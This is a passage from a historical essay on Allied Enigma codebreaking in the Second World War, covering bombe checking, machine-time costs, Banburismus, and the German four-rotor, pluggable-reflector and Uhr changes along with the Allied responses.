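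The limit therefore restricted the choice of cribs. To stay within four stops per wheel order, a menu needed at least 16 letters if it had no closures, 14 with one, 11 with two and eight with three. When a menu was too weak, the Americans telephoned Bletchley Park to ask for more links.

The codebreakers could also save work by running fewer wheel orders. German key-makers avoided putting a rotor in the same place two days running, so if the codebreakers knew the previous day's wheel order, they could rule out 28 of the 60 possible orders. This saved the time needed to run those orders and check their stops.

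The checker tested each stop on a checking machine, which had a keyboard, lamps, and copies of the three rotors and the reflector, but no plugboard. The checker set the rotors to the position of the stop and pressed the key for the partner that the bombe had given. The lamp that lit showed the partner of the next letter on the menu. The checker then moved the rotors to the position for the next link, pressed the key for that partner, and continued until every letter on the menu had a partner.

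The checker then looked for contradictions. If A and D both had H as their partner, for example, the stop was false, because a cable joins only two letters. The bombe could miss this contradiction if H was not on the menu. Current still reached H's row of the diagonal board, but no rotors were connected to that row, so it went no further. Codebreakers called this a legal contradiction. If H was on the menu, the bombe should have rejected the position without stopping. Codebreakers called this an illegal contradiction. It meant that the bombe had a fault, and the checker called a technician.

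The checkers also looked for faults that could make the bombe miss the right key. A short circuit, for instance, might keep every wire live, and the machine would run past the correct position without stopping. If a wheel order had produced no good stop, the operator disconnected one link of the menu to make the bombe stop somewhere. The checker then checked that this position satisfied every link except the disconnected one. If it did not, something was wrong with the machine or the way the operator had used it.

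The Americans were willing to give up some of a menu's strength to keep this test simple. If a menu was strong enough to give less than one stop per wheel order, they usually left a link off the bombe and gave it only to the checker. The operator could then get a test stop by removing a single link, and the checker had a piece of evidence that the bombe had not used.

A stop went by teleprinter to Hut 6, Welchman's section at Bletchley Park, if it had either no contradictions or one legal contradiction involving a letter at the end of a branch. According to the detachment's instructions, a stop with one such contradiction could still be correct, presumably because a single wrong letter in the crib or the intercepted message could have caused the contradiction.

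### The machine gun

Turing thought a machine could do much of the checking. When the bombe stopped, its wiring already held all the deductions about the other letters on the menu, so a second device could check them for contradictions. He called this device a machine gun because of the noise it made.

The device first moved the voltage from the false guess to the partner that the bombe had not ruled out, so the live wires showed what followed from that partner. A telephone-exchange rotary switch then connected each row of the diagonal board in turn to a set of 26 relays. If two relays closed for the same letter, the deductions gave that letter two partners, so the stop was false. If the device found no contradiction, it printed the rotor position and the plugboard pairs, and the bombe carried on.

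Turing allowed five seconds for this test, compared with a tenth of a second for each rotor position on the bombe, but it had far fewer positions to examine. He imagined a crib that took 25 minutes to run and gave 100 stops per wheel order, twenty times what people could handle. Testing those stops would add about eight minutes. Testing all 17,576 positions this way would take more than 24 hours.

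The cost formula given earlier needs another term for a second machine test:

total cost = setup + N × m₁ + N × f₁ × m₂ + N × f₁ × f₂ × h

Here m₁ and m₂ are the times taken by the fast and slow tests, f₁ is the fraction of candidates that the fast test wrongly passes, and f₂ is the fraction of those that the slow test also passes. The slow test is practical because f₁ is so small. In Turing's example the bombe passes one position in 176, so a second test that took 176 times as long as the first would double the machine time. The actual second test took about fifty times as long. A fast test can also be fairly crude, provided it rarely rejects the right answer, because the slow test can reject many of the wrong answers it passes.

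Turing was describing a plan, but engineers later fitted the device to a small number of bombes, known as Jumbos. In Carter's emulation, only 16 of the 2,373 stops from the 14-letter menu without a closure were free of contradictions. At five minutes per check, the figure used in the earlier invented example, a person would need almost 200 hours to check them all. At five seconds per check, the device would take 3.3 hours and leave the person 80 minutes of work.

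The saving depended on the second test checking for contradictions that involved letters outside the menu, which the first test had ignored. Running the bombe's test again on the 2,373 stops would have rejected none of them.

Turing also considered shortcuts that risked losing the right key. Some menus consisted of two separate six-letter pieces with no closures, which produced an enormous number of stops. At the right position, deductions from one piece nearly always led to the other through the diagonal board, but at most false stops they did not. Turing proposed making the bombe skip every position where the two pieces remained unconnected, which would occasionally miss the key but save a great deal of time. He also mentioned plans for a "majority vote" device to handle doubtful evidence, which would reject a position only if it contradicted, say, three pieces of evidence.

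### Finding the true key among the survivors

Bletchley Park called a stop without contradictions a "story". Every story correctly deciphered the part of the crib that the codebreakers had used for the menu, so choosing between stories required evidence that the search had not already used.

German rules for choosing keys helped the codebreakers reject wrong settings. The key-makers never joined two neighbouring letters of the alphabet on the plugboard, and they used exactly ten cables. In Carter's example, rules of this kind reduced the 16 stories to six. The ban on neighbouring letters was no doubt meant to make the keys less predictable, but it gave the codebreakers another way to recognise wrong ones. Some bombes had a socket that applied this ban automatically.

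Wartime papers also describe a way to score the remaining stories. A story fixes some plugboard pairs and some unswapped letters, and its score depends on how many complete plugboard settings would fit them. The more settings that fit, the more likely the story is to be true. The best of Carter's six stories fitted 210 settings and scored 10, while the next best scored 5. The scale was logarithmic, so the best story was about ten times as likely as the next best, and it was the true one. When there were many stories, the codebreakers could discard those with low scores without examining them, at the risk of discarding the right one. Carter could not establish how often they did this.

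The final check was to decipher more of the message. A cryptanalyst guessed the missing plugboard pairs, set up a replica Enigma and looked beyond the crib for what one wartime account called "signs of German clear text". At first only a few short groups of letters might look like German, because some of the pairs were still wrong. The cryptanalyst kept changing the doubtful pairs until the rest of the text gradually became readable, or gave up and tried another candidate setting.

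This check required more ciphertext than the crib covered. At the first public demonstrations of a rebuilt bombe at Bletchley Park, the operators used a wartime training crib that began with the German for "weather forecast". Carter reports that the machine stopped twice on the known wheel order and that one stop was false. The other led to all ten plugboard pairs, and a replica Enigma with those settings deciphered all 16 letters of the crib. But the rest of the message had not survived, so the team could not work out the ring settings or the starting position that the German operator had chosen.

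## The price of machine time at Bletchley Park, 1940–1943

Bletchley Park had too few people to check stops, which limited which cribs were worth running. In the first years of the war, it also had too few bombes to run them on, so the codebreakers in its naval section did part of the search by hand.

### What a bombe cost

The historian Christopher Smith studied the surviving papers of the Government Code and Cypher School, the agency based at Bletchley Park, for *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014). The agency had a budget of £100,000 to develop the bombe. In December 1940 the manufacturer, the British Tabulating Machine Company, quoted £7,500 each for twelve more bombes. The total of £90,000 equalled a year's pay for 225 junior cryptanalysts at the top of their £260 to £400 scale. Each machine contained about a million soldered connections and ten miles of wire.

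The bombes were also expensive to run. In July 1942 the agency estimated that each one required about ten operators and mechanics, who all needed pay, rations and housing. The estimate was about right. The bombe section's report, published in edited form as *Historical background*, records 1,939 staff and 211 machines at the end of the war in Europe, or about nine people per machine.

| Year | Bombes at year's end | Jobs run during the year | Agency staff in December |
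|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | 273 | 674 |
| 1941 | 16 | 1,344 | 1,584 (March 1942) |
| 1942 | 49 | 4,655 | 3,116 |
| 1943 | 99 | 9,193 | 6,864 |

The machine numbers come from the end-of-war report and the rest from Smith. Smith calls the yearly totals "runs", but the report lists the same 1,344 for 1941 as "jobs done". A job was evidently one menu tried on as many wheel orders as needed, since five bombes could have run 1,344 single wheel orders in less than a week. The two sources differ slightly for 1942, where the report's running totals imply 4,155 jobs. One of the figures probably contains a miscopied digit.

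### Sharing too few machines

The first bombe started work in March 1940 and the second in August. That month Frank Birch, who ran the section that handled German naval intelligence, wrote that Turing was sure he could break naval Enigma and keep it broken with ten machines. "Well can't we have 10 machines?" he asked. In November the manufacturer, which had other urgent government orders, warned that deliveries would fall behind unless the agency ordered less. A year after Birch's letter there were still only six bombes.

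Two sections competed for the bombes: Hut 6, which attacked army and air force Enigma, and Hut 8, Turing's section, which attacked naval Enigma. In June 1941 the agency had five bombes and Hut 8 could generally use one, according to Erskine's *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (2008). Hugh Alexander, who later ran Hut 8, recalled that its sudden demands for more machine time seriously disrupted Hut 6's work. The agency had no formal system for dividing the time until 1942, when it set up a "Bombe control" committee. Smith cites the organisation theorist Christopher Grey, who thinks the committee succeeded partly because many of its members had been friends since before the war.

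Historians disagree about why the agency mechanised as it did. Jon Agar, who studied the British civil service, argues that technical specialists in the middle ranks persuaded their classically educated superiors to adopt machines, and he uses Bletchley Park as an example. Smith objects that the agency had employed a few mathematicians since the early 1930s without mechanising its codebreaking. Birch, a historian, and the deputy head Edward Travis, a naval officer, did most to win support for the bombe. In Smith's view, the agency bought machines and organised their use only when a crisis forced it to. Even the committee was created in a wider reorganisation in February 1942, after complaints from inside the agency and from the ministries it served.

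The dates support Smith's account. A crisis explains why the agency found the money, but the agency still needed a design to spend it on, and that came from specialists of the kind Agar describes. The early hesitation was also more reasonable than Smith allows, because in 1940 nobody knew whether such an expensive machine would work, or whether it would break Enigma if it did.

### The naval problem

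The German navy chose three rotors from a set of eight, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 wheel orders, compared with 60 for the army and air force. At 10.4 minutes per wheel order, a bombe running without a break would need 58 hours to test one crib on all 336. It took far longer in practice because operators also had to set up the bombe, change its drums and deal with stops. Erskine puts the average at about 50 wheel orders a day, so one bombe would need almost seven days per crib. With ten staff per machine, that is about 67 person-days of work by operators and mechanics, whether or not the crib was right. The navy usually changed the wheel order every two days.

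At the end of 1939, Turing thought of a way to shorten the list of wheel orders (possible rotor arrangements) to be tested, although he was not sure it would work in practice. The method, later called Banburismus, used pairs of messages to identify the right-hand and middle rotors. The bombes then had to run only the wheel orders that remained.

### Lining up two messages

The method relied on how naval operators chose the rotor position at which each message began. An operator took a three-letter group from a book, say YLA, and typed it on the Enigma from a basic position that the whole network used that day. The three letters that lit up gave the message's starting position. He then disguised the original group with printed bigram tables, which replaced letters two at a time, and sent the result. With captured or reconstructed tables, the codebreakers could recover YLA, but they did not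 know what starting position it stood for.

The codebreakers could still compare messages. Sale's lecture notes, *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma*, give an example with the groups YLA and YLO. Both begin with YL, so the left-hand and middle rotors must have started in the same positions for both messages, and only the right-hand rotor started in a different one. The true starting positions are BUC and BUL, nine places apart. After nine letters, the first operator's machine reaches the second's starting position, and from then on both machines go through the same sequence of positions.

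Two machines in step turn the same letter into the same cipher letter, so their ciphertexts match wherever the original messages do. In ordinary text this happens at about one position in 16, because some letters are much more common than others. When the machines are out of step, the ciphertexts match at only about one position in 26. A codebreaker could therefore slide one ciphertext along the other and look for the offset with unusually many matches. Sale's two messages, each of 51 letters, have nine matches at the correct offset and no more than three at any of the other eleven offsets he shows.

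The codebreakers did this with long sheets of paper printed in Banbury, which gave the method its name. Each sheet had a column for each letter of the message, with the alphabet printed down it. They punched out the letters of each ciphertext, laid one sheet over another and counted the holes that coincided. A few missed repeats could change the result, and in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, Sale explains that punching took longer than comparing the letters by eye but was far more accurate, especially for tired people working at speed.

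### Weighing the evidence in decibans

A high count could also occur by chance, so the codebreakers needed to know how much to trust it. Turing explained the calculation in a wartime paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, published in 2015. It uses Bayes' theorem, which he called the factor principle:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

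Multiplying many such factors by hand is slow, so Turing took logarithms and added them. His unit, the deciban, is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26, so ten decibans multiply the odds by ten.

Sale's example of a day's results includes two messages with the groups RWC and RWL. At an offset of 13 they overlap by 100 letters, of which 14 are repeats, compared with about four expected by chance. Before anyone counts the repeats, the right-hand rotors could be 1 to 25 places apart in either direction, giving 50 possible alignments. If one of them is right, the odds against any particular alignment are 49 to 1.

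A repeated letter is 26/16 times as likely if the alignment is right as if it is wrong. A pair of different letters is 0.975 times as likely, which is (15/16) / (25/26).

| Evidence | Calculation | Decibans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of 1 to 49 | 10 × log₁₀(1/49) | −16.9 |
| 14 repeated letters | 14 × 10 × log₁₀(26/16) | +29.5 |
| 86 pairs of different letters | 86 × 10 × log₁₀(0.975) | −9.5 |
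| Total | | about +3 |

Three decibans correspond to odds of about 2 to 1 in favour. The repeats have made this alignment about a hundred times more likely than it was, but it still has a one in three chance of being wrong.

Sale's list gives better odds, 6 to 1 in favour. The simple calculation treats all repeats alike, but four of the 14 came in a row, which is much more likely when both messages contain the same word or part of a word. Turing dealt with this in the companion *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions*, also published in 2015. He gave separate scores to single repeats, pairs, runs of three and so on, based on how often each occurred in messages the codebreakers had already read. A run of eight was so certain to be right that he saw no need for statistics on longer ones.

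### From alignments to wheel orders

A correct alignment helped identify the right-hand rotor, because that rotor had a notch that moved the middle one, and the notch was in a different place on each of the first five rotors. Sale considers these different positions a German mistake. In the example with starting positions BUC and BUL, the right-hand rotor turned from C to L without moving the middle rotor. Rotor II would have moved it when turning from E to F, and rotor IV when turning from J to K, so neither can have been on the right.

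At first the codebreakers knew only that the two positions were nine places apart, not that they were C and L. They had to combine the distances from many pairs of messages until those distances fitted the alphabet in only a few ways. The navy's three extra rotors all had their notches in the same places, so the codebreakers could not use this test to tell them apart.

Identifying the right-hand rotor cut the 336 possible wheel orders to 42, and identifying the middle one as well cut them to six. According to Erskine, Banburismus generally left between three and sixty. At 50 wheel orders a day, one bombe could run three in about an hour and a half, sixty in 29 hours, and all 336 in almost seven days.

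German rules for choosing keys sometimes shortened the list of possible wheel orders further. For example, the navy always used at least one of its three extra wheels and never put the same wheel on the left three times in a month. The codebreakers also had to do the work only once every two days. Once they had the wheel order for the first day, they always broke the second with a crib, usually very quickly.

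### The work behind Banburismus

Banburismus took a lot of labour and intercepted messages. Hut 8 ideally wanted 400 messages from one day. The method was still possible with 300, but parts of it became much harder. If operators chose their three-letter groups at random, 400 messages would contain about 118 pairs with the same first two letters. Comparing each pair at every offset from −25 to +25 would take about 6,000 counts, before anyone started on the pairs that shared only their first letter.

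Frederic Freeborn's section used punched-card equipment to find groups of letters that occurred in more than one message. It punched a separate card for every three-letter sequence, so 500 messages of 150 letters each needed about 75,000 cards.

Hut 8 also needed the current bigram tables before it could begin. In the spring of 1941 it reconstructed a set with the help of a captured list of the February keys. About 90 per cent of genuine naval messages contained the word EINS, German for "one". The codebreakers worked out how the Enigma would encipher EINS at each of 16,900 rotor positions on a given day, then searched that day's messages for the results. About one match in four was genuine, and each genuine match could reveal up to three entries in the tables.

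Before that, progress had been very slow. The codebreakers began work on the messages of 8 May 1940 with incomplete tables, and others had given up on them before Hugh Foss found the key in November. The first bombe menu from that attempt produced 256 stops, all of them false. Dummy messages added to the difficulty because they ended in strings of consonants that repeated at a different rate from real German. By August 1941 the method was so reliable that, according to Sale, Hut 8 failed on only one two-day period of Dolphin, the main naval key, during the rest of the war.

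The Germans changed the bigram tables in November 1941, and Hut 8 could not use Banburismus again until captured replacements arrived in January. The interruption showed how much machine time the method had been saving. In early December, Bletchley Park had to put all its working bombes, twelve of sixteen, to work on a single day's Dolphin key, the one for 30 November, which left none for Hut 6.

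### Finding cribs

Bombes also used machine time on cribs that turned out to be wrong. They ran 36,002 jobs over the whole war, according to the end-of-war report. Of these, 20,414 came "up", evidently meaning they produced the key, and 505 missed it. The remaining 15,083 jobs, or 42 per cent, found nothing, presumably because in most cases the crib was wrong or the middle rotor had moved partway through it.

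A full naval search took one bombe almost seven days, so menus with a 30 per cent chance of success, the estimate Carter quotes, would use about 22 machine-days for every key found. Doubling that chance to 60 per cent would save 11 machine-days per key. The people who found good cribs therefore saved as much machine time as several extra bombes could have supplied.

Birch did not appreciate this at first. In August 1940 he believed his section was supplying cribs "of 90% certainty" and that Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn were wasting them. Hut 8's codebreakers were already joking about the "certain cribs" they received. According to Erskine, Birch wanted them to try cribs that had 100,000 possible answers, which would have taken at least eight months even with enough bombes and staff.

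Good cribs came from people who knew the traffic well. They might recognise a routine report from its length, its call sign and the time of transmission, and guess that it began "VORHERSAGEBEREICH SIEBEN", the heading of a weather forecast for area seven. They also looked for messages the Germans had repeated in another cipher that the British could already read.

U-boat weather reports were an especially useful source of cribs. A U-boat shortened its observations with a codebook and enciphered them on Enigma. A German shore station deciphered the report and passed it to a weather centre, which broadcast the same observations in a simpler cipher. Bletchley Park's weather section read this broadcast. Hut 8 then put the observations back into the U-boat's code and had a crib for the original message. The method worked only while Hut 8 had the current edition of the codebook, which meant capturing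 one from a German ship.

Hut 6 also put skilled people on this work. Its army and air force watches each always had one person recording how messages began, to find new cribs and keep track of old ones. Its codebreakers drew up their own menus until a few months before the end of the war in Europe, partly because they thought it important to stay in touch with routine work.

### When bombes became plentiful

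In June 1943 about 70 three-rotor bombes were in service, and Hut 8 could run a crib on all 336 wheel orders when it needed to. Three months later it officially gave up Banburismus. At Erskine's average of 50 wheel orders a day for each bombe, the time for a full naval search had fallen as follows:

| Date | Working bombes | Wheel orders per day | Time for 336 if every bombe worked on them |
|---|---|---|---|
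| June 1941 | 5 | 250 | 32 hours |
| Early December 1941 | 12 | 600 | 13 hours |
| June 1943 | about 70 | about 3,500 | 2.3 hours |

Hut 6 had to postpone work when the bombes were used for a naval search. In June 1941 a full search would have taken all five of the agency's bombes more than a day, so it was worth spending weeks or months of skilled work on tables, sheets and statistics to shorten the list of wheel orders. By mid-1943 seven bombes, a tenth of the total, could finish the same search in a day. Shortening the list still saved machine time, but no longer enough to justify the skilled work.

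More bombes did not replace the work of finding cribs. Banburismus had sometimes let Hut 8 manage without a crib, because the distances between messages could provide a menu for the bombe. Once Hut 8 gave up Banburismus, every search needed a crib, and there were far more machines to supply with them.

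## German changes to Enigma and the Allied response, 1942–1945

While Hut 8 was learning to read Dolphin reliably, the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a stronger machine. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had noticed in 1941 that they were sinking far fewer ships, and he suspected that the Allies were reading his messages. His superiors assured him this was impossible, but he had the machines changed anyway.

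### The fourth rotor

According to Wilcox, Dönitz could not adopt an entirely new machine because the U-boats still had to communicate with the rest of the navy. The navy instead fitted a thin fourth rotor between the left-hand rotor and the reflector. With this rotor in a neutral position, the machine enciphered exactly like a three-rotor Enigma.

The U-boats switched to the four-rotor Enigma on 1 February 1942, according to Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4*. Bletchley Park, which called the new U-boat key Shark, already knew how the fourth rotor was wired because a U-boat had mistakenly sent a message with four rotors in December 1941 and then repeated it with three.

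Even though the codebreakers knew the wiring, the search took too long. The new rotor stayed still during a message, so it and its reflector acted as a single reflector with 26 settings, according to Crypto Museum's *Umkehrwalze D*. To test one crib, a three-rotor bombe would have had to run each of the 336 naval wheel orders 26 times, a total of 8,736 runs. At Erskine's average of 50 runs a day, this would have taken one bombe about 175 days. The sixteen bombes that existed at the end of 1941 would together have needed 11 days, but the navy changed the wheel order every two days. Apart from a few lucky days, the codebreakers could not read Shark until December.

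### U-559 and the weather signals

On 30 October 1942, British warships forced the submarine U-559 to the surface off Port Said, Egypt. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson and Able Seaman Colin Grazier swam across and climbed inside, although it was filling with water. They handed documents up to Tommy Brown. The submarine sank suddenly, and Fasson and Grazier drowned.

The documents included two U-boat codebooks, the Short Weather Cipher and the Short Signal Book. The weather book let Hut 8 make cribs again from German shore stations' broadcasts. On 13 December the codebreakers discovered that these cribs needed only a three-rotor search. The shore weather stations had three-rotor machines, so U-boats put the fourth rotor in its neutral position whenever they reported the weather.

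Three of the four rotors had the same daily settings for weather reports as for the rest of Shark. The bombes could therefore find those settings first, in at most 336 runs, and the codebreakers then tried the 26 positions of the new fourth rotor on an ordinary message. Without the weather reports, the fourth rotor would have multiplied the work by 26 instead of adding only 26 short trials.

Bletchley Park could now read Shark, usually about a day and a half late and occasionally ten days late. On 10 March 1943, a new edition of the weather book cut off the supply of cribs. Nine days later, the codebreakers got back into Shark using the other book from U-559. Wilcox writes that by the end of June, they could break Shark only with a machine that could search all four rotors.

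### The American bombe

The US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, had begun designing such a machine in the spring of 1942 because it doubted that the British would deliver the one they had promised. It knew little about the British bombe. According to Burke (2002), in *It Wasn't All Magic*, the Americans had apparently still not heard of the diagonal board or the British methods for ruling out wheel orders by early summer. They first planned an electronic machine that would make 10,000 tests a second, then worked out that it would need to make millions. Joseph Desch, an engineer at the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, studied the plans for almost two months and concluded that an electronic bombe was impossible because it would need too many vacuum tubes, which would produce too much heat and use too much power.

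Desch proposed a machine with spinning rotors instead, and the navy approved it in September 1942. The Americans planned to build 336, one for every wheel order. The rotors would turn too fast to stop at the right place, so an electronic memory would record the position of each possible solution. The machine would then brake, run backwards to that position, test the solution again and print it if it passed.

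Desch expected 3,000 stops for each wheel order with menus he considered typical, which would take 13.5 hours. About one stop in three would produce a printed setting, so the 336 machines would print about a third of a million settings for a single crib. People would need 28,000 hours to check them at five minutes each, the figure used in earlier examples.

OP-20-G's Enigma specialist hoped better menus would reduce the stops to fewer than 700 and the time to three hours. Even then, about 40,000 printed settings would have needed checking each day, which would have taken more than 3,300 hours of work. (Burke later gives 40,000 as the number for a single run.) The navy approved the design despite these estimates.

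In service, a run on the American machine took 20 minutes, a fortieth of the time Desch had first estimated, and usually printed about five results. The improvement came from better menus, since the finished machine turned at about 1,725 revolutions a minute, half the speed Desch had planned. By mid-1942 the British had learned to choose 15-letter cribs that gave no more than a dozen stops and five printed settings in a run.

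The Americans took much longer to learn to draw up good menus than to build the machines. In November 1943 Howard Engstrom, who ran OP-20-G's machine section, went to England and received what Burke describes as something like a lecture on wasting bombes on weak menus. He had to agree to go back to British cribs and menus. His section also built electronic attachments that rejected unlikely stops. One kept only stops that left at least one letter without a plugboard cable. Once the Americans could draw up good menus, they decided that only a few of their older bombes needed the more general of these devices.

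### Why the machines came late

Turing visited the Americans in December 1942. He thought it a pity to build a machine "to do all this stopping if it is not necessary", and he doubted that anyone could keep it in working order. He had reason to doubt it, since the fastest rotors flew apart in tests and engineers had to dodge the fragments. Some young naval officers found a possible remedy in racing tyres, which manufacturers were reinforcing with rayon. The gears did not line up until an engineer who knew about automatic car transmissions took over. The two prototypes, Adam and Eve, sprayed oil and at first ran for only a few minutes at a time.

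On 28 May 1943 Adam completed a run that gave the codebreakers a U-boat key. Engstrom said this one result "paid for the entire project". But in the last week of July, none of the factory's thirteen newly assembled production machines worked. Their rotors changed shape slightly at high speed and made false electrical contacts. Desch had the rotors reworked, and by mid-November more than fifty bombes were running in Washington.

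The worst of the U-boat war was over by then. Dönitz had begun to withdraw his submarines from the North Atlantic on 22 May, six days before Adam's successful run. Better radar, aircraft carriers, more secure convoy codes and existing British work on Shark had contributed to his defeat. Burke concludes that the American bombes arrived "a bit too late".

The American four-rotor bombe could test a four-rotor wheel order in 20 minutes, while a three-rotor bombe would have taken four and a half hours. By the spring of 1944 the average delay in finding the daily U-boat key had fallen to 12 hours. The British admitted that their own four-rotor bombes performed poorly, and they left the U-boat keys to the US Navy. By that autumn the American machines were spending 60 per cent of their time on German army and air force keys.

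The navy built 121 bombes, about a third as many as it had originally planned. Each weighed about two and a half tons and held 16 sets of four rotors. Burke says only that the cost was in the millions of dollars. The project employed more than 1,000 manufacturing workers at its height, and Wilcox counts 600 women of the naval reserve and 200 sailors who helped build the machines.

### The rewirable reflector

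The German air force made a more dangerous change on 1 January 1944, when it began to use a reflector that operators could rewire. The Germans called this reflector Dora, and the British called it Uncle Dick.

The idea of a pluggable reflector was almost as old as the military Enigma. Ostwald and Weierud (2016), in *History and Modern Cryptanalysis of Enigma's Pluggable Reflector*, found that the manufacturer had described it to the German army's cipher office in 1929, but the office was not interested. The armed forces ordered more than 11,000 of the reflectors in 1940 but took almost four years to put any into service.

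The new reflector had one fixed pair of contacts and 12 wires that could join the other 24 contacts in any pairs, allowing 316,234,143,225 arrangements. A bombe could ignore the plugboard when it tested a closure, but it had to copy the path of the current through the rotors and reflector exactly, so the codebreakers could not set it up without knowing the reflector wiring. One bombe would have taken about 375 million years to try every wiring with all sixty wheel orders.

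The codebreakers needed a method that could also work out the reflector's wiring from the crib. Ostwald and Weierud used one on a real air force message of 11 March 1945. It was similar to Hand Duenna, a method described by Hugh Alexander of Hut 8. They had 242 letters of ciphertext with the matching German text and assumed that the left-hand rotor had not moved. This let them treat that rotor and the reflector as a single unit that joined the 26 letters in 13 unknown pairs.

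For each arrangement of the other two rotors, the program guessed the plugboard partners of one letter of the German text and its cipher letter. It could then trace the current from both ends to the unknown unit, which revealed one of the 13 pairs. Wherever those letters occurred again, the same guess either revealed more pairs or produced a contradiction. Each new pair could also reveal a plugboard cable. The 351,520 rotor arrangements and 602 ways to guess the two partners gave about 212 million cases, nearly all of which soon led to a contradiction. Finally, separating the left-hand rotor from the reflector took only 78 trials.

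This method needs far more known text than a bombe does. Ostwald and Weierud suggest that a quarter of their message, about 60 letters, might be enough, whereas 14 letters could provide a good bombe menu.

Allied engineers built machines for the new problem. Codes and Ciphers' *D Uncle Walter*, a transcript of part of the US Army bombe detachment's 1944 report, gives these times:

| Method | Time |
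|---|---|
| Five mathematicians working by hand | about 2 weeks per wiring |
| A machine called Giant | 3 to 4 weeks per menu |
| A four-rotor bombe with a pluggable reflector | 16 days per menu |
| Duenna, built by the US Navy | 24 hours |

The Germans changed the wiring every ten days, so Duenna was the only one of these that could regularly find it while it was still useful. The US Army built another machine for the same purpose. Once the codebreakers had a wiring, they could plug it into an extension on an ordinary bombe and use it until the next change.

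The codebreakers rarely had to rely on such machines, because the Germans introduced the reflector piecemeal. Many operators kept the old reflector but used the same key sheet as those with the new one, with the same wheel order, ring settings and plugboard. The bombes could break the day's key from a message sent with the old reflector, and the codebreakers then had only the new reflector's wiring to find. Since they knew the rotors and plugboard, they could work out from each letter of a crib which two contacts a wire joined, so a fairly short crib could reveal most of the wiring. They found the first wiring in this way on 2 January 1944, a day after the reflector came into use.

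The reflector was also awkward to rewire, so the operators changed it only every ten days. They often confused the two procedures, and British listening stations sometimes overheard them arguing about it.

Ostwald and Weierud quote a post-war US Army assessment that universal adoption of the reflector would have left only "a trickle of solutions". Even those would eventually have stopped, because codebreakers found new cribs in the messages they had already read. Codes and Ciphers' *Tentative List of Enigma and Other Machine Usages* (1945) describes the reflector as "widespread though not yet universal" by March of that year. By then the codebreakers had had more than a year to prepare.

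### The Enigma Uhr

In July 1944 the air force also introduced the Enigma Uhr, or "clock", a wooden box attached to the side of the machine. Its 20 plugs replaced the ten plugboard cables, and a switch with 40 positions changed the connections between them. Operators could choose a new position for every message (Crypto Museum, *Enigma Uhr*).

At 30 of the Uhr's 40 positions, the plugboard no longer swapped letters in pairs, so A could become Z while Z became some other letter. The diagonal board relied on this pairing and was useless against these messages. A bombe could still test closures without the board, but it needed longer cribs and stronger menus.

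In *Non-Reciprocal Stecker*, the US Navy codebreakers Campaigne and Gleason (1944) considered whether another attachment could replace the diagonal board. They showed that at the 30 irregular positions the 20 connected letters formed either cycles of 14, 4 and 2 letters or cycles of 12 and 8. With an ordinary cable, a machine can deduce one half of a swap from the other. In a cycle of 14, it would need 13 links to deduce the last. They decided that such an attachment was impractical, but suggested checking the cycle lengths after the bombe had produced a possible solution.

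The Uhr caused less trouble than this suggests. Some operators did not know the new procedure, so others sent them the same messages again on the ordinary key. Within days the codebreakers had the same text in both forms. The connections inside the Uhr never changed, so once the codebreakers had worked out one position, they could predict the other 39.

In November 1944 the air force began to send the switch position as a disguised four-letter group, and the Uhr messages became unreadable again. The codebreakers eventually took a message for which they had the basic key and tried all 40 positions. At position 28 it decrypted into German from the fifth letter onwards. As with the fourth rotor, the extra setting should have multiplied the work but added only a few trials, because the rest of the key was the same with and without the new device.

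### What German cryptographers believed

After the war, Allied interrogators asked German specialists how secure they had thought Enigma was. Among them was Erich Hüttenhain, chief cryptanalyst at OKW/Chi, the cipher office of the Armed Forces High Command. His section attacked difficult foreign ciphers and looked for weaknesses in German ones. The answer recorded by TICOM, the Allied programme that investigated German codebreaking, was that Enigma was unbreakable if operators followed their instructions. A vast installation of punched-card machines might break it, but this was "only slightly possible".

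The specialists therefore thought that an attack was conceivable but far too expensive to be likely. The method outlined in the interrogation was to make large catalogues of how Enigma enciphered the letter E at every position without a plugboard, which resembles Hut 8's search for EINS more than it does the bombe. They were right that an attack would need a great deal of machinery, but wrong to think that no enemy would find it worthwhile. By the end of the war, the British and the US Navy had more than 330 bombes between them.

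Hüttenhain reasoned in the same way about Typex, a British machine similar to Enigma. According to TICOM's *Detailed Interrogations of Dr. Huettenhain*, he said codebreakers could solve the simpler commercial Enigma if they knew the rotors and had a crib. For Typex, he multiplied the difficulty by 676 and decided a solution was not worth attempting, even before allowing for the many possible wheel orders. This calculation is sound only if no part of the key can be tested separately, and the British were reading Enigma because many parts of its key could be. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, similarly criticizes German reasoning about cipher machines for neglecting the machines' practical mathematics.

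The Germans told their interrogators that they had made no great effort against Typex because they thought Enigma could not be solved. A serious attack on Typex might have taught them how to attack Enigma, and so corrected that belief. They were interested in machinery, however. Dahlke's *The Auxiliary Devices of OKW/Chi* describes devices that OKW/Chi designed between 1942 and 1945 for the statistical analysis of messages.

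The specialists' cautious judgment became more definite by the time it reached commanders. When Dönitz raised his suspicions, the High Command told him that nobody could break Enigma and suggested other reasons for his losses, such as aerial reconnaissance, a traitor, or equipment that located U-boats from their radio signals. These explanations were plausible because they were sometimes true. Before attacking a target they had learned about from Enigma, the British also usually sent an aircraft where the Germans would see it, so that reconnaissance would seem to explain the attack.

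German security reviews found only theoretical weaknesses. Counting the possible keys could not reveal that weather stations had the wrong machine, that two reflectors shared a key sheet, or that operators were repeating messages. The reviewers would have had to study real traffic as an enemy would to find those faults.

The Germans also missed chances to learn from other countries. *Der Fall Wicher*, a US National Security Agency history, describes a 1938 visit to the Czech codebreaking service by OKW/Chi staff led by Wilhelm Fenner, who had orders not to question the Czechs in detail. Fenner had also been among the officials who rejected the rewirable reflector in 1929. *Delusions of Intelligence* blames flaws in Germany's organisation for the failure to discover that the Allies were reading Enigma, and these episodes fit that explanation. The specialists claimed that Enigma was safe if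 used correctly, but nobody was making sure that operators used it correctly.

### Cheaper changes that could have worked

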